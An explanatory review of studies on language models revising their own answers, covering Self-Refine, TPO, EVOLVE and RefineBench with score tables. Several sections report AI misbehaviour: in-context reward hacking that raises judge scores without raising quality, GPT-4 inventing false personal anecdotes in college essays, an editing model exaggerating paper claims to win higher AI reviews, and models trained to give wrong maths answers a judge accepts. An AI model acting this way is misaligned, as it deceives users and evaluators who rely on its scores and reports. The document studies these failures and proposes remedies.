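One round of revision with relevant legal articles did better than four rounds with general rules, and took less than half the time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the articles, because the one-round method also used a stricter revision prompt, with instructions not to encourage harm even in fiction and to use an empathetic tone.

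A model could also pass this test by giving useless answers. Delage and colleagues therefore had the judges give each revision a separate score of 0 or 1, which was supposed to drop if the revision became evasive. But in all 12 results, the percentage of revisions that scored 1 is exactly 100 minus the percentage that were harmful, so the score gives no separate information about usefulness. Delage and colleagues reviewed the judges' reasoning, but no human readers scored the revisions.

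### Which tasks gain from a second look

Removing harm is a narrow goal, and the prompt specifies what the model should look for. Madaan and colleagues tested their Self-Refine loop on seven tasks with more varied goals, using GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were among the strongest models of early 2023. They gave the model examples of feedback that picks out a specific phrase and proposes a concrete change. The table shows each model's gain over its own first answer, in percentage points.

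| Task | Measured by | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a sentence that uses up to 30 given concepts | Automatic check | +9.0 | +23.0 | +30.0 |
| Making code faster | Automatic check | +8.2 | +3.6 | +8.7 |
| School mathematics | Automatic check | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | People and GPT-4 | +27.2 | +19.8 | +49.2 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | People and GPT-4 | +21.6 | +31.8 | +32.4 |
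| Inventing acronyms | People and GPT-4 | +14.8 | +10.0 | +25.6 |
| Making code more readable | People and GPT-4 | +13.9 | +35.4 | +28.8 |

For the last four tasks, people compared a subset of the outputs without knowing which was the revision. GPT-4 was a cheaper substitute for human judges on dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, and for readability it estimated the share of variables with suitable names. Its preferences matched people's 82% of the time on sentiment, 71% on dialogue and 68% on acronyms. Random guessing would match 50% of the time if every comparison had a winner, so GPT-4 was a rather rough substitute on acronyms. In some of these comparisons, it was also judging its own revisions.

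The average gain was about 9 points on the tasks with an automatic check and 26 on the others, but the two averages don't measure the same thing. GPT-4's gain of 49.2 on dialogue is the margin by which judges preferred the revision (74.6%) to the draft (25.4%), and a small but consistent improvement could produce a margin that large. Madaan and colleagues' headline average gain of about 20 points mixes preference margins with changes in success rates.

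The differences between tasks mostly fit the supporters' argument. A model may struggle to work 30 concepts into a sentence at the first attempt, but it can easily check afterwards which ones are missing. Mathematical mistakes are harder to spot. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was that everything looked good, so the loop had almost no criticism to act on. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

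Madaan and colleagues also read through 70 attempts at the code and mathematics tasks. Bad feedback caused 94% of the failed revisions: it put the error in the wrong place (33%) or suggested the wrong fix (61%). In the other 6%, the model applied good feedback incorrectly. For these tasks, then, giving good feedback was much harder than applying it. Weaker models had trouble with both. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often repeated its draft or made up a conversation, even when the researchers supplied the feedback.

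Good feedback clearly helped on some tasks. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with its first answers, 48.0 after revising without feedback, 54.0 with generic feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback, so over 40% of the gain came without any feedback. Critiques may have helped the large models in Constitutional AI so little because the revision prompt already stated what was wrong.

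Madaan and colleagues tested whether Self-Refine wins simply because it makes more attempts. They had ChatGPT write four separate answers and asked people to compare them with one revised answer. People preferred the revised answer to all four.

### Using a reward model to guide the rewrites

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, combined self-revision with a reward model. Their method, TPO, changes none of the writer's weights. In its standard form it works as follows:

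1. The model writes five answers to the question, and the reward model scores them. All five go into a pool.
2. The system picks the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in the pool.
3. The model writes a critique explaining why the better answer won and where the worse one fell short.
4. The model turns the critique into instructions for improvement.
5. The model writes five new answers based on those instructions. The reward model scores them, and they join the pool.
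6. The system repeats steps 2 to 5 once more, then returns the highest-scoring of the 15 answers.

For the question "How do you get water in the desert?", the model criticized its low-scoring answer as too simple and praised its high-scoring one for describing several methods. It then turned the reward model's preference into written instructions to add more examples and explain the limits of each method, and its next answer did both.

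Li and colleagues tested TPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no preference training (Llama SFT), Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The table's first row shows scores from FsfairX, the reward model that guided the rewrites. The other rows show results from separate benchmarks. XSTest measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems.

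| Measure | Llama SFT | Llama Instruct | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX reward on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts | −4.1 → −0.6 | −0.5 → 1.3 | −0.4 → 1.1 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 16.8 → 40.5 | 34.9 → 48.5 | 38.5 → 60.5 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 27.8 → 33.0 | 36.9 → 39.1 | 45.7 → 53.4 |
| Arena Hard | 44.1 → 69.7 | 59.0 → 69.5 | 53.8 → 72.2 |
| XSTest | 87.8 → 90.4 | 88.7 → 89.6 | 87.1 → 90.7 |
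| MATH-500 | 61.8 → 71.2 | 66.4 → 71.6 | 57.6 → 62.2 |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. Llama Instruct gained 13.6 points on AlpacaEval before the adjustment for length and only 2.2 after it, which suggests that most of the raw gain came from longer answers. The large gains on Arena Hard are not adjusted for length. The gains of 4.6 to 9.4 points on MATH-500 are more convincing, because that benchmark grades whether answers are correct, regardless of how a reward model scores them. Some of that gain could still have come from choosing the best of 15 answers rather than from revising them.

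Two other results support TPO. In one test, a different reward model guided Llama SFT's rewrites and FsfairX only scored the results. FsfairX gave these answers an average of 0.1, higher than the −0.6 it gave to answers rewritten under its own guidance. The gain therefore wasn't specific to one reward model, although both could share a fault such as a bias toward long answers. In the other, GPT-4 compared TPO's answers with best-of-n sampling. TPO produced only 15 answers per question, yet GPT-4 preferred its choice to the best of 30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to the best of 60 in 57.5%. Rewriting therefore seems to have improved the answers more than selection alone, though the count of 15 leaves out the computation used for critiques.

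Li and colleagues also tried a larger search, running TPO on Llama SFT for five rounds with 20 answers in each. Compared with standard TPO, this raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by another 15.2 points and the length-adjusted rate by 4.8, but MATH-500 rose by only 0.6 and XSTest fell by 0.8.

### Why the returned score never falls

TPO returns the highest-scoring answer in its pool, and answers never leave the pool. Let $C_t$ be the pool after round $t$ and $y_0$ an original draft, which is in the pool from the start. Then

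$$\max_{y\in C_t} r(x,y)\;\geq\;\max_{y\in C_{t-1}} r(x,y)\;\geq\;r(x,y_0)$$

because adding answers to a pool can't lower its maximum. The score of the returned answer can therefore never be lower than the draft's. Any revision system gets the same guarantee if it keeps the original as a candidate and returns whichever version scores highest.

The proof makes no assumptions about $r$, so it holds even if $r$ doesn't measure quality. Suppose the judge gives every answer a random score from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draft would score 0 on average, and the best of 15 answers would score about 1.74. The developer would see a large and reliable improvement, even though the judge had in effect picked an answer at random.

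Any gain in quality depends on how closely the scores track quality. If both follow normal distributions across the 15 answers, with correlation $\rho$, the chosen answer is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean in score, but $1.74\rho$ standard deviations above it in quality. The gain in quality is therefore 0.87 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.5 and zero when the correlation is zero. If the correlation is negative, the chosen answer is on average worse than a typical one.

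The same reasoning applies to a single answer. If the score is quality plus an error, keeping the higher-scoring version means only that

$$\Delta\text{quality}+\Delta\text{error}\;\geq\;0$$

so quality can fall by as much as the error grows. In the wine stain example, this rule would choose the version padded with a compliment and repeated advice over the clear one.

The guarantee also covers only the answer the system returns, and new versions can get worse on average. When Li and colleagues tried TPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score of its new answers fell over successive rounds, which they attribute to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions. The best score in the pool couldn't have fallen, so a developer who looked only at the returned answers would have missed this decline.

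A later method produced some results that are harder to explain. In *Textual Self-Attention Network*, Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had the model analyze the four highest-scoring answers and combine their strengths, instead of contrasting the best with the worst. Their method, TSAN, also returns the answer that FsfairX scores highest, yet on one test set the average FsfairX reward for Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model, fell from 2.47 to 1.96. That could happen only if the baseline answers weren't in the pool or the scoring differed in some other way.

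The other measures for Qwen-3-Plus also conflict. After revision, its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. Its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 47.3 to 72.1.

The results were clearer for gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI. TSAN improved all seven measures, including MATH-500, which rose from 96.0 to 97.6. TPO, which Mo and colleagues also ran on that model, raised both AlpacaEval win rates by over 2 points but lowered the FsfairX reward from 1.63 to 1.44 and the MATH-500 score by 1 point.

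### Training a model to revise its own answers

A model's score can fall as it rewrites its answers if there is no rule for keeping the best version. In *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to improve their own answers three times in a row. The Skywork reward model scored every version. With one prompt, the average score fell from 7.77 to 5.47 for Llama, from 1.43 to 0.26 for Qwen and from 10.38 to −2.44 for Gemma. With two other prompts, all three models also ended below their starting scores.

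Zeng and colleagues concluded that small models need training to revise well, and developed a method called EVOLVE. It uses ordinary preference data, in which each question $x$ comes with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$. In the first stage, the model learns to write the better answer both from the question alone and from the question plus the worse answer. The second stage uses the quantity

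$$v(y_1\to y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x,y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x,y_1)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x,y_1)}$$

which measures how far training has shifted the model towards writing $y_2$, and away from repeating $y_1$, when $y_1$ is the draft. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is

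$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac12-v(y_l\to y_w)\right)^2+\left(\tfrac12+v(y_w\to y_l)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term of the loss trains the model to replace a worse draft with a better answer, and the second trains it not to do the reverse. Zeng and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 80% and ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) the remaining 20%.

The trained model then generated data for another round of training by answering new questions and revising each answer three times. The Skywork model's scores determined which versions became the better and worse answers. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores after different kinds of training. Each cell gives the score for first answers, then the score after three revisions.

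| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.9 → 13.8 | 12.7 → 8.1 | 12.7 → 8.0 |
| Two rounds of iterative DPO | 34.1 → 34.5 | 33.5 → 27.8 | 29.6 → 23.7 |
| EVOLVE, before generating its own data | 19.1 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 27.1 | 17.4 → 23.5 |
| EVOLVE, after two rounds of its own data | 45.0 → 62.3 | 46.8 → 63.3 | 38.0 → 50.3 |

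Ordinary preference training produced much better first answers, but revising them still made them worse on balance on two of the three measures. With EVOLVE, revision helped on all three. The length-adjusted gain was as large as the raw gain, unlike TPO's, so longer answers don't seem to explain it. The final model returned its last version without any reward model choosing among candidates.

This is probably the best evidence for self-revision on open-ended tasks, although LLM judges did the scoring. It also put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-4o (57.5) and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (39.3) on length-adjusted AlpacaEval. The small model is unlikely to have been more capable overall than one 50 times its size, so the ranking probably reflects what AlpacaEval rewards more than overall capability. On two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers, three revisions added only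 1.7 and 1.4 points.

Zeng and colleagues also generated training data without a judge, by labeling the fourth version of every answer as better than the first. After two rounds of training, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score had risen from 19.1 to 28.4 for first answers and from 28.8 to 41.3 for revised ones. The Skywork reward model agreed with these labels in 68.4% of pairs in one round and 62.7% in the next, and a second reward model gave nearly the same figures. So even a model trained to revise failed to raise the score about a third of the time.

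The training did little to make the model a good critic. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of the loop in which the model evaluated each answer before revising it, and the scores improved less than when it revised without an evaluation. In one example, two pairs of shoes cost $99 together, $5 less than a pair of boots. The model evaluated an answer of $94 for the boots as factually correct, although the $5 should have been added, not subtracted, to get $104.

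## The sceptical case: revision can raise the score without raising quality

When a revision loop relies on a judge like the one that accepted the wrong price for the boots, a mistake can stay in the answer and even raise its score. Researchers who doubt that revision works expect this to happen often. A judge's score is partly error, so an editor can raise it without improving the answer, which is often easier than improving it. For example, an editor needs some knowledge of stains to make the wine stain answer more accurate, but not to add a compliment.

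Reward hacking usually comes up in discussions of training, where an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to raise a reward. Pan and colleagues argue that a revision loop can produce it without changing any weights. By following the judge's feedback round after round, the model revising the text searches for a version that the judge rates highly, whether or not it deserves the rating. They call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within the model's context, meaning the text in its prompt.

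### What five rewrites did to college essays

Pan and colleagues tested this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications by 2019, before chatbots could have helped them. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author, and GPT-4 did the same in a second run. The models and the human raters used the same rubric, scoring conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style before giving an overall score, so different instructions can't explain a gap between the judge and the raters.

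With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the five rewrites, the online judge's scores climbed and then leveled off well above the human scores, which fell at the last rewrite. The offline judge graded the same essays without the earlier rounds in its prompt, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 could grade these essays roughly as people did, but it scored them too high when its prompt included the earlier rounds.

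They also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, which gave four settings and 92 series of rewrites per model. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5.

| Earlier rounds the author saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between online judge and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

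Whether the author and judge saw the same history mattered more than the amount of context, which can't explain this pattern. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the two had more text between them than when both saw one, yet the gap was smaller. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model given nearly the same text misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly approves. As the shared history grows, the short instructions assigning each copy its role also make up less of the prompt.

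This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Each setting also had only 23 essays, so the two mixed settings could have had a real gap that didn't reach significance.

Conventions was the only rubric quality on which both the online judge and the human raters kept giving higher scores as the rewriting continued. On the others, the human scores stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell during the last few. This matches what Bai and colleagues saw when they read their samples from Constitutional AI.

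In one GPT-3.5 example, a student describes learning to lead a choral speaking team. The original ends with a joke about the team reaching the top three. The second rewrite added two general sentences about trust and leadership in response to the judge's request for deeper reflection, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9. By the fourth rewrite, the joke was gone and the essay ended with more general remarks about being empathetic and inclusive.

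The same example shows how noisy the judge's scores were. The third rewrite was identical to the second, but its score for details fell from 9 to 7.

### Why GPT-4 seemed to do better

With GPT-4, the online judge's scores were still higher than the human ones, but the human scores also rose in the later rewrites. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and an example from the GPT-4 run suggests another possible reason for the higher human scores.

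The original essay in that example gives general advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. In its second rewrite, GPT-4 made up a difficult college semester when a line from the philosopher Seneca had helped the writer. The depth score rose from 7 to 9. The next rewrite added a best friend named Lisa, a successful lawyer with her own advice about happiness, and the judge praised this as a real-world example.

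None of this was in the original, and most college applicants haven't been to college yet. A rater who sees only one version of an essay can't tell that its anecdotes are false. If other GPT-4 essays also gained invented details, the judge and the raters could both have scored them higher even though no honest applicant could use them. One example can't show how common this was, but it means that agreement with human raters doesn't always prove a revision is better.

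### Self-approval that grows from round to round

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own revisions. They define a model's self-bias as the average difference between the score $\hat\theta_i$ that it gives to its own output and the true score $\theta_i$:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\right)$$

In the main test, six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian, then criticized and revised their translations for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25.

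Xu and colleagues took most of the true scores from an automatic measure that compares a translation with a correct one. They also had a graduate student score 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds. The table shows the models' self-bias measured against the student's scores.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
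| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

GPT-4's scores for its own translations rose by about 6.5 points, more than the penalty for a major error, but the student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations.

Some of this growth follows from the loop's acceptance rule, which prevents the score from falling. The growth is less informative than the finding that quality stayed the same even though the models had approved every change.

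In one example, the original sentence describes 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human annotator scored the translation −11. After two revisions, the error remained and the annotator's score was still −11. GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect 0, although the revisions had done little more than replace "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated".

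Xu and colleagues also tested whether models overrate text simply because it is in their own style. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations produced by a separate translation system. Before paraphrasing, GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the translations. Afterwards, all three models' bias had increased, mainly because they rated the paraphrases as improvements when they were actually worse translations.

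Revision did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, but no more accurate, according to an automatic measure. Someone reading only the English might well prefer the later versions, so whether revision helped here depends on whether the reader needs to know what the Yoruba sentence meant.

Revision had a clearer benefit on the 30-concept writing task that Madaan and colleagues had also used. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every concept rose from about 2% to about 20% over five rounds, then stalled. GPT-3.5's own estimate of its success had risen much faster than the real figure, so a model can overrate its revisions even when they are helping.

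Selecting answers can increase self-bias without any revision. When Xu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write several translations and pick the one it scored highest, its bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. With more candidates, the top-scored translation was more likely to be one the model had badly overrated.

A larger model and outside feedback each reduced the problem. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 leveled off after the fifth round of revision, while that of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept growing. Translations improved when the feedback came from a separate scoring model that could see a correct translation.

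All these models are old, but later work suggests that judges still favor their own output and that style is only part of the reason. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less likely to wrongly prefer their own answers. When further rewording removed more stylistic clues, the preference came back, because the judges could still recognize their answers from the opinions in them.

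### Higher review scores for the same experiments

Essays and translations give an editor a lot of freedom. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) set stricter limits and asked whether a model could get research papers better reviews without improving the research. Some AI conferences have begun to try AI-written reviews, so authors may soon have a reason to revise their papers for an AI reviewer.

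The study used more than 500 unpublished preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. An editing model could rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and similar sections. It could also rephrase the description of the methods without changing the facts, but could not alter the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

In each of up to eight rounds, the process worked as follows:

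1. The editing model read three AI reviews of the current best version and planned changes in response.
2. It edited the paper, and the reviewer model wrote three new reviews.
3. A judge compared the new reviews with the reviews of the original paper.
4. The system kept the new version if the reviews had become more favorable and a combination of the score and the judge's comparison beat the previous best.

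In each main experiment, the same model both edited and reviewed the papers. The table shows the average score it gave out of 10 and the share of papers that gained at least one point.

| Reviewer | Original score | Revised score | Gain | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |

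Across the three models, the average gain was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Chance can't account for much of that. When Sonnet 4, the least consistent reviewer, reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.28. If we averaged three such reviews for each of eight equally good versions, the highest average would typically exceed their true score by only about 0.2 points.

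Unlike most revision systems, this one was searching for ways to raise the score. Yang and colleagues also tested an agent that revised papers for the same number of rounds without that adversarial goal. On a smaller set of papers, it raised Sonnet 4's scores by 0.90 points, against 1.53 for the full system, and Sonnet 4.5's by 0.55, against 1.02. A single rewrite after one set of reviews raised them by only 0.33 and 0.25 points. So repeated revision in response to a judge can raise scores considerably even when the editor isn't trying to exploit the judge.

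Revision increased praise more reliably than it reduced criticism. The reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds, but harsher about its weaknesses in 31.6%. In about one in six of the rounds where the score rose, the review also became harsher about the weaknesses.

When a paper's main weakness was a gap in its experiments, such as testing on a single dataset, its score tended to stop rising at around 5.0 to 5.5, so the reviewers could still recognize some problems that rewriting couldn't solve.

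### Whether clearer writing explains the gains

One reply is that the revised papers were better. Clear writing helps readers, and conference review forms usually ask about it, so a clearer paper deserves a somewhat higher score.

Yang and colleagues accept this but argue that it doesn't explain everything. They describe a paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10 after revision. The reviewer had complained that it used only two datasets. The revised paper called them complementary, and the reviewer then listed the same datasets among its strengths, although a milder version of the complaint remained. Its score for scientific contribution also rose, from 2 to 3 out of 4. Better writing could justify a higher score for presentation, but the contribution hadn't changed.

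In another experiment, a different model reviewed the revised papers, and the average gain was 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the reviewer was the model that had guided the revision. If the whole gain had come from clearer writing, most of it should have remained under a new reviewer. Over a third of it disappeared, which suggests that the editor had partly adapted to how one model scores papers. The rest could be real improvement, or it could come from faults that all three models share.

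No human reviewers scored the revised papers, though their scores could have helped settle this. Yang and colleagues had three people compare the original and revised versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which, but only to judge whether the scientific content was the same. By the study's threshold, it was the same in 20 of the 30 pairs. The three people gave high marks for keeping the methods and experimental setup, but an average of only 0.97 out of 2 for keeping the conclusions and main claims.

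In some papers, the editor therefore seems to have changed the claimed findings as well as the presentation. This doesn't justify the higher scores, since the unchanged experiments couldn't support stronger claims. But it means the result partly reflects exaggeration as well as framing. Human reviewers might also have raised their scores, either because the papers were clearer or because the new framing misled them.

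### More convincing wrong answers

Mathematics problems avoid this uncertainty because each answer is either right or wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used school mathematics problems to test what happens when a model learns from its own judgments. The model wrote each answer from scratch and training changed its weights, so this was not revision. The experiment is still relevant because many revision loops also use a judge that can't see the correct answer.

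Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, wrote four answers to each training problem. A copy of the model accepted or rejected them, and direct preference optimization then trained the model to write answers like the accepted ones. Zhou checked the results against correct answers that neither the judge nor the training process used.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. The model had mostly learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated, so the problem came from the judge, not the training method.

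The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou prevented the model from reasoning step by step before answering, which left it with many wrong answers for the judge to accept. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate}-\text{accuracy}=(1-a)f-am\;\leq\;1-a$$

With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct can be at most 0.80, and it reached 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, it started with an accuracy of 0.84 on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge ended up accepting slightly fewer answers than were correct. The danger is therefore greatest when the model is usually wrong, which is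 also when its answers most need revision.

Other judges often accepted the same wrong answers. In one run, the share accepted by a Gemma model rose from 76% to 92%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen model rose from 57% to 77%. Even when three judges from different developers all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed after training.

Acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs with Gemma as both writer and judge, and hardly changed in the other two.

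Zhou found a similar effect with best-of-n selection, which involves no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou kept one that the same model, acting as judge, approved. As the number of programs to choose from rose from one to 16, the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, while the gap between the judge's approval rate and that share grew from 0.20 to 0.59. Many revision systems end with the same kind of selection, so this experiment is closer to revision than the training experiment is.

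### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before evaluating the one it is given. The judge then accepts the given answer only if the two match.

In a test on 128 problems, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers as a judge when told to solve the problem itself. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the answer it was judging was still in its prompt. The model could solve about 93% of the problems on its own, so its earlier mistakes as a judge came mainly from relying on the answer it was given.

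The improvement occurs because a judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes exactly the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself, which for this judge set a limit of about 7%. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the answer it was judging. In three runs, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the writer's accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

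*Do Before You Judge* (2025) had already proposed a related method, in which a judge uses its own answer as a reference.

Whether the remedy works depends on how well the judge can solve the problem. In the coding experiment, requiring an 8-billion-parameter judge to commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between approval and success from 0.38 to 0.23. The same requirement increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

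It also needs answers the judge can match. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem end in the same number, but two good college essays may have nothing in common. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to a rubric before reading an open-ended answer, but did not test this. Pan and colleagues gave their judge a rubric from the start and its scores still rose too far, so a rubric alone may not be enough.

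For open-ended revision, most of the human evidence in these studies comes from the essay experiment, with about 2,760 gradings of the rewritten essays. That experiment covers one kind of writing and two models, both several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so current models might do better still. But the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested were much newer than GPT-4, and revision still raised the scores they gave when the underlying experiments stayed the same.

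## The conditional case: revision helps when the feedback adds information

The editor in Yang and colleagues' experiment learned from the reviews what the AI reviewer disliked, but nothing that could repair the research. Other feedback gives the writer new information. A failed test can show that a program crashes on an empty list, and an accountant can point out a tax rule that the draft ignored. Researchers who take the conditional view expect revision to work well with such feedback and to achieve little without it, because a model that criticizes its own answer has only the question and the knowledge it already used to write the answer.

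They also expect revision to help weak drafts more than strong ones, because a strong draft has fewer faults to fix and more good material that revision could damage.

### The break-even condition

Zhang's formula for the change in accuracy also shows when revision breaks even. Suppose a share $a$ of the drafts is good, and revision repairs a share $f$ of the bad ones and spoils a share $b$ of the good ones. The change in the share of good answers is $(1-a)f-ab$, which is positive only if

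$$\frac{f}{b}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

When half the drafts are good, revision raises the share of good answers if it repairs bad drafts at a higher rate than it spoils good ones. When 80% are good, the repair rate must be more than four times the spoil rate. An editor that repairs 30% of bad drafts and spoils 10% of good ones would raise the share of good answers from 50% to 60%, but would lower a share of 80% to 78%.

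The same method can therefore look good with a weak writer and bad with a strong one, as Zhang's repair and harm rates for Llama-3.1-8B showed.

Good feedback can improve both rates. A failed test helps the editor find the fault, which raises $f$, and a passed test gives it a reason to leave the answer alone, which lowers $b$. If the test is always right and the system stops as soon as a draft passes, $b$ is zero and revision can't reduce the share of good answers, a guarantee that a model's own opinion of its draft doesn't provide.

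The condition treats every answer as either good or bad. That suits mathematics and code better than essays, where one edit can improve the first paragraph and weaken the second.

### Self-correction in reasoning

Early studies of self-revision reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested different tasks with different feedback. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested repeated self-correction on reasoning benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to *RefineBench*, they found that models often failed to improve consistently without high-quality outside feedback. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* also emphasized feedback quality.

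*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the problem. CRITIC bases its critiques on the output of external tools, while SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to train the model to correct itself over several turns. SCoRe and Zeng and colleagues' EVOLVE complicate the conditional view because the extra information arrives during training, so the model needs no outside feedback when it revises.

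### Revising with and without the marking criteria

In about 10% of the 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, users asked for some kind of revision. Some users say exactly what they want changed, and others just ask for a better version.

In late 2025, *RefineBench* compared the two situations on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam and South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then corrected them. Experts with PhDs reviewed a sample of 854 items and judged 96% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item.

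Each of 34 models wrote an answer and could revise it up to four times, either unguided or guided by the checklist items its last answer had failed. The table shows pass rates for some of the models.

| Model | First answer | After unguided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
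| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

All 34 models gained at least 22 points with feedback. Without it, 20 ended slightly worse than they began, and the largest gain was 2.6 points. According to the paper's abstract, large open models in general reach near-perfect results with feedback, but DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model to pass 90%.

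The guided scores need careful interpretation because the feedback consisted of the marking criteria, which GPT-4.1 also used to mark the revisions. Few users could list everything their ideal answer should contain, and a criterion drawn from a reference answer may reveal part of that answer. So the scores show that models can satisfy specific demands, which is easier than turning an ordinary user's remarks into an equally good answer.

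A further test gave two models the whole checklist without telling them which items their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. With guided feedback they had reached 94.7% and 69.7%, so the checklist alone produced roughly 70% of the gain from guided feedback. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they fixed most of those and still struggled with the rest. They could mostly fix a fault once they knew the grading criteria, but had much more trouble working out the criteria themselves.

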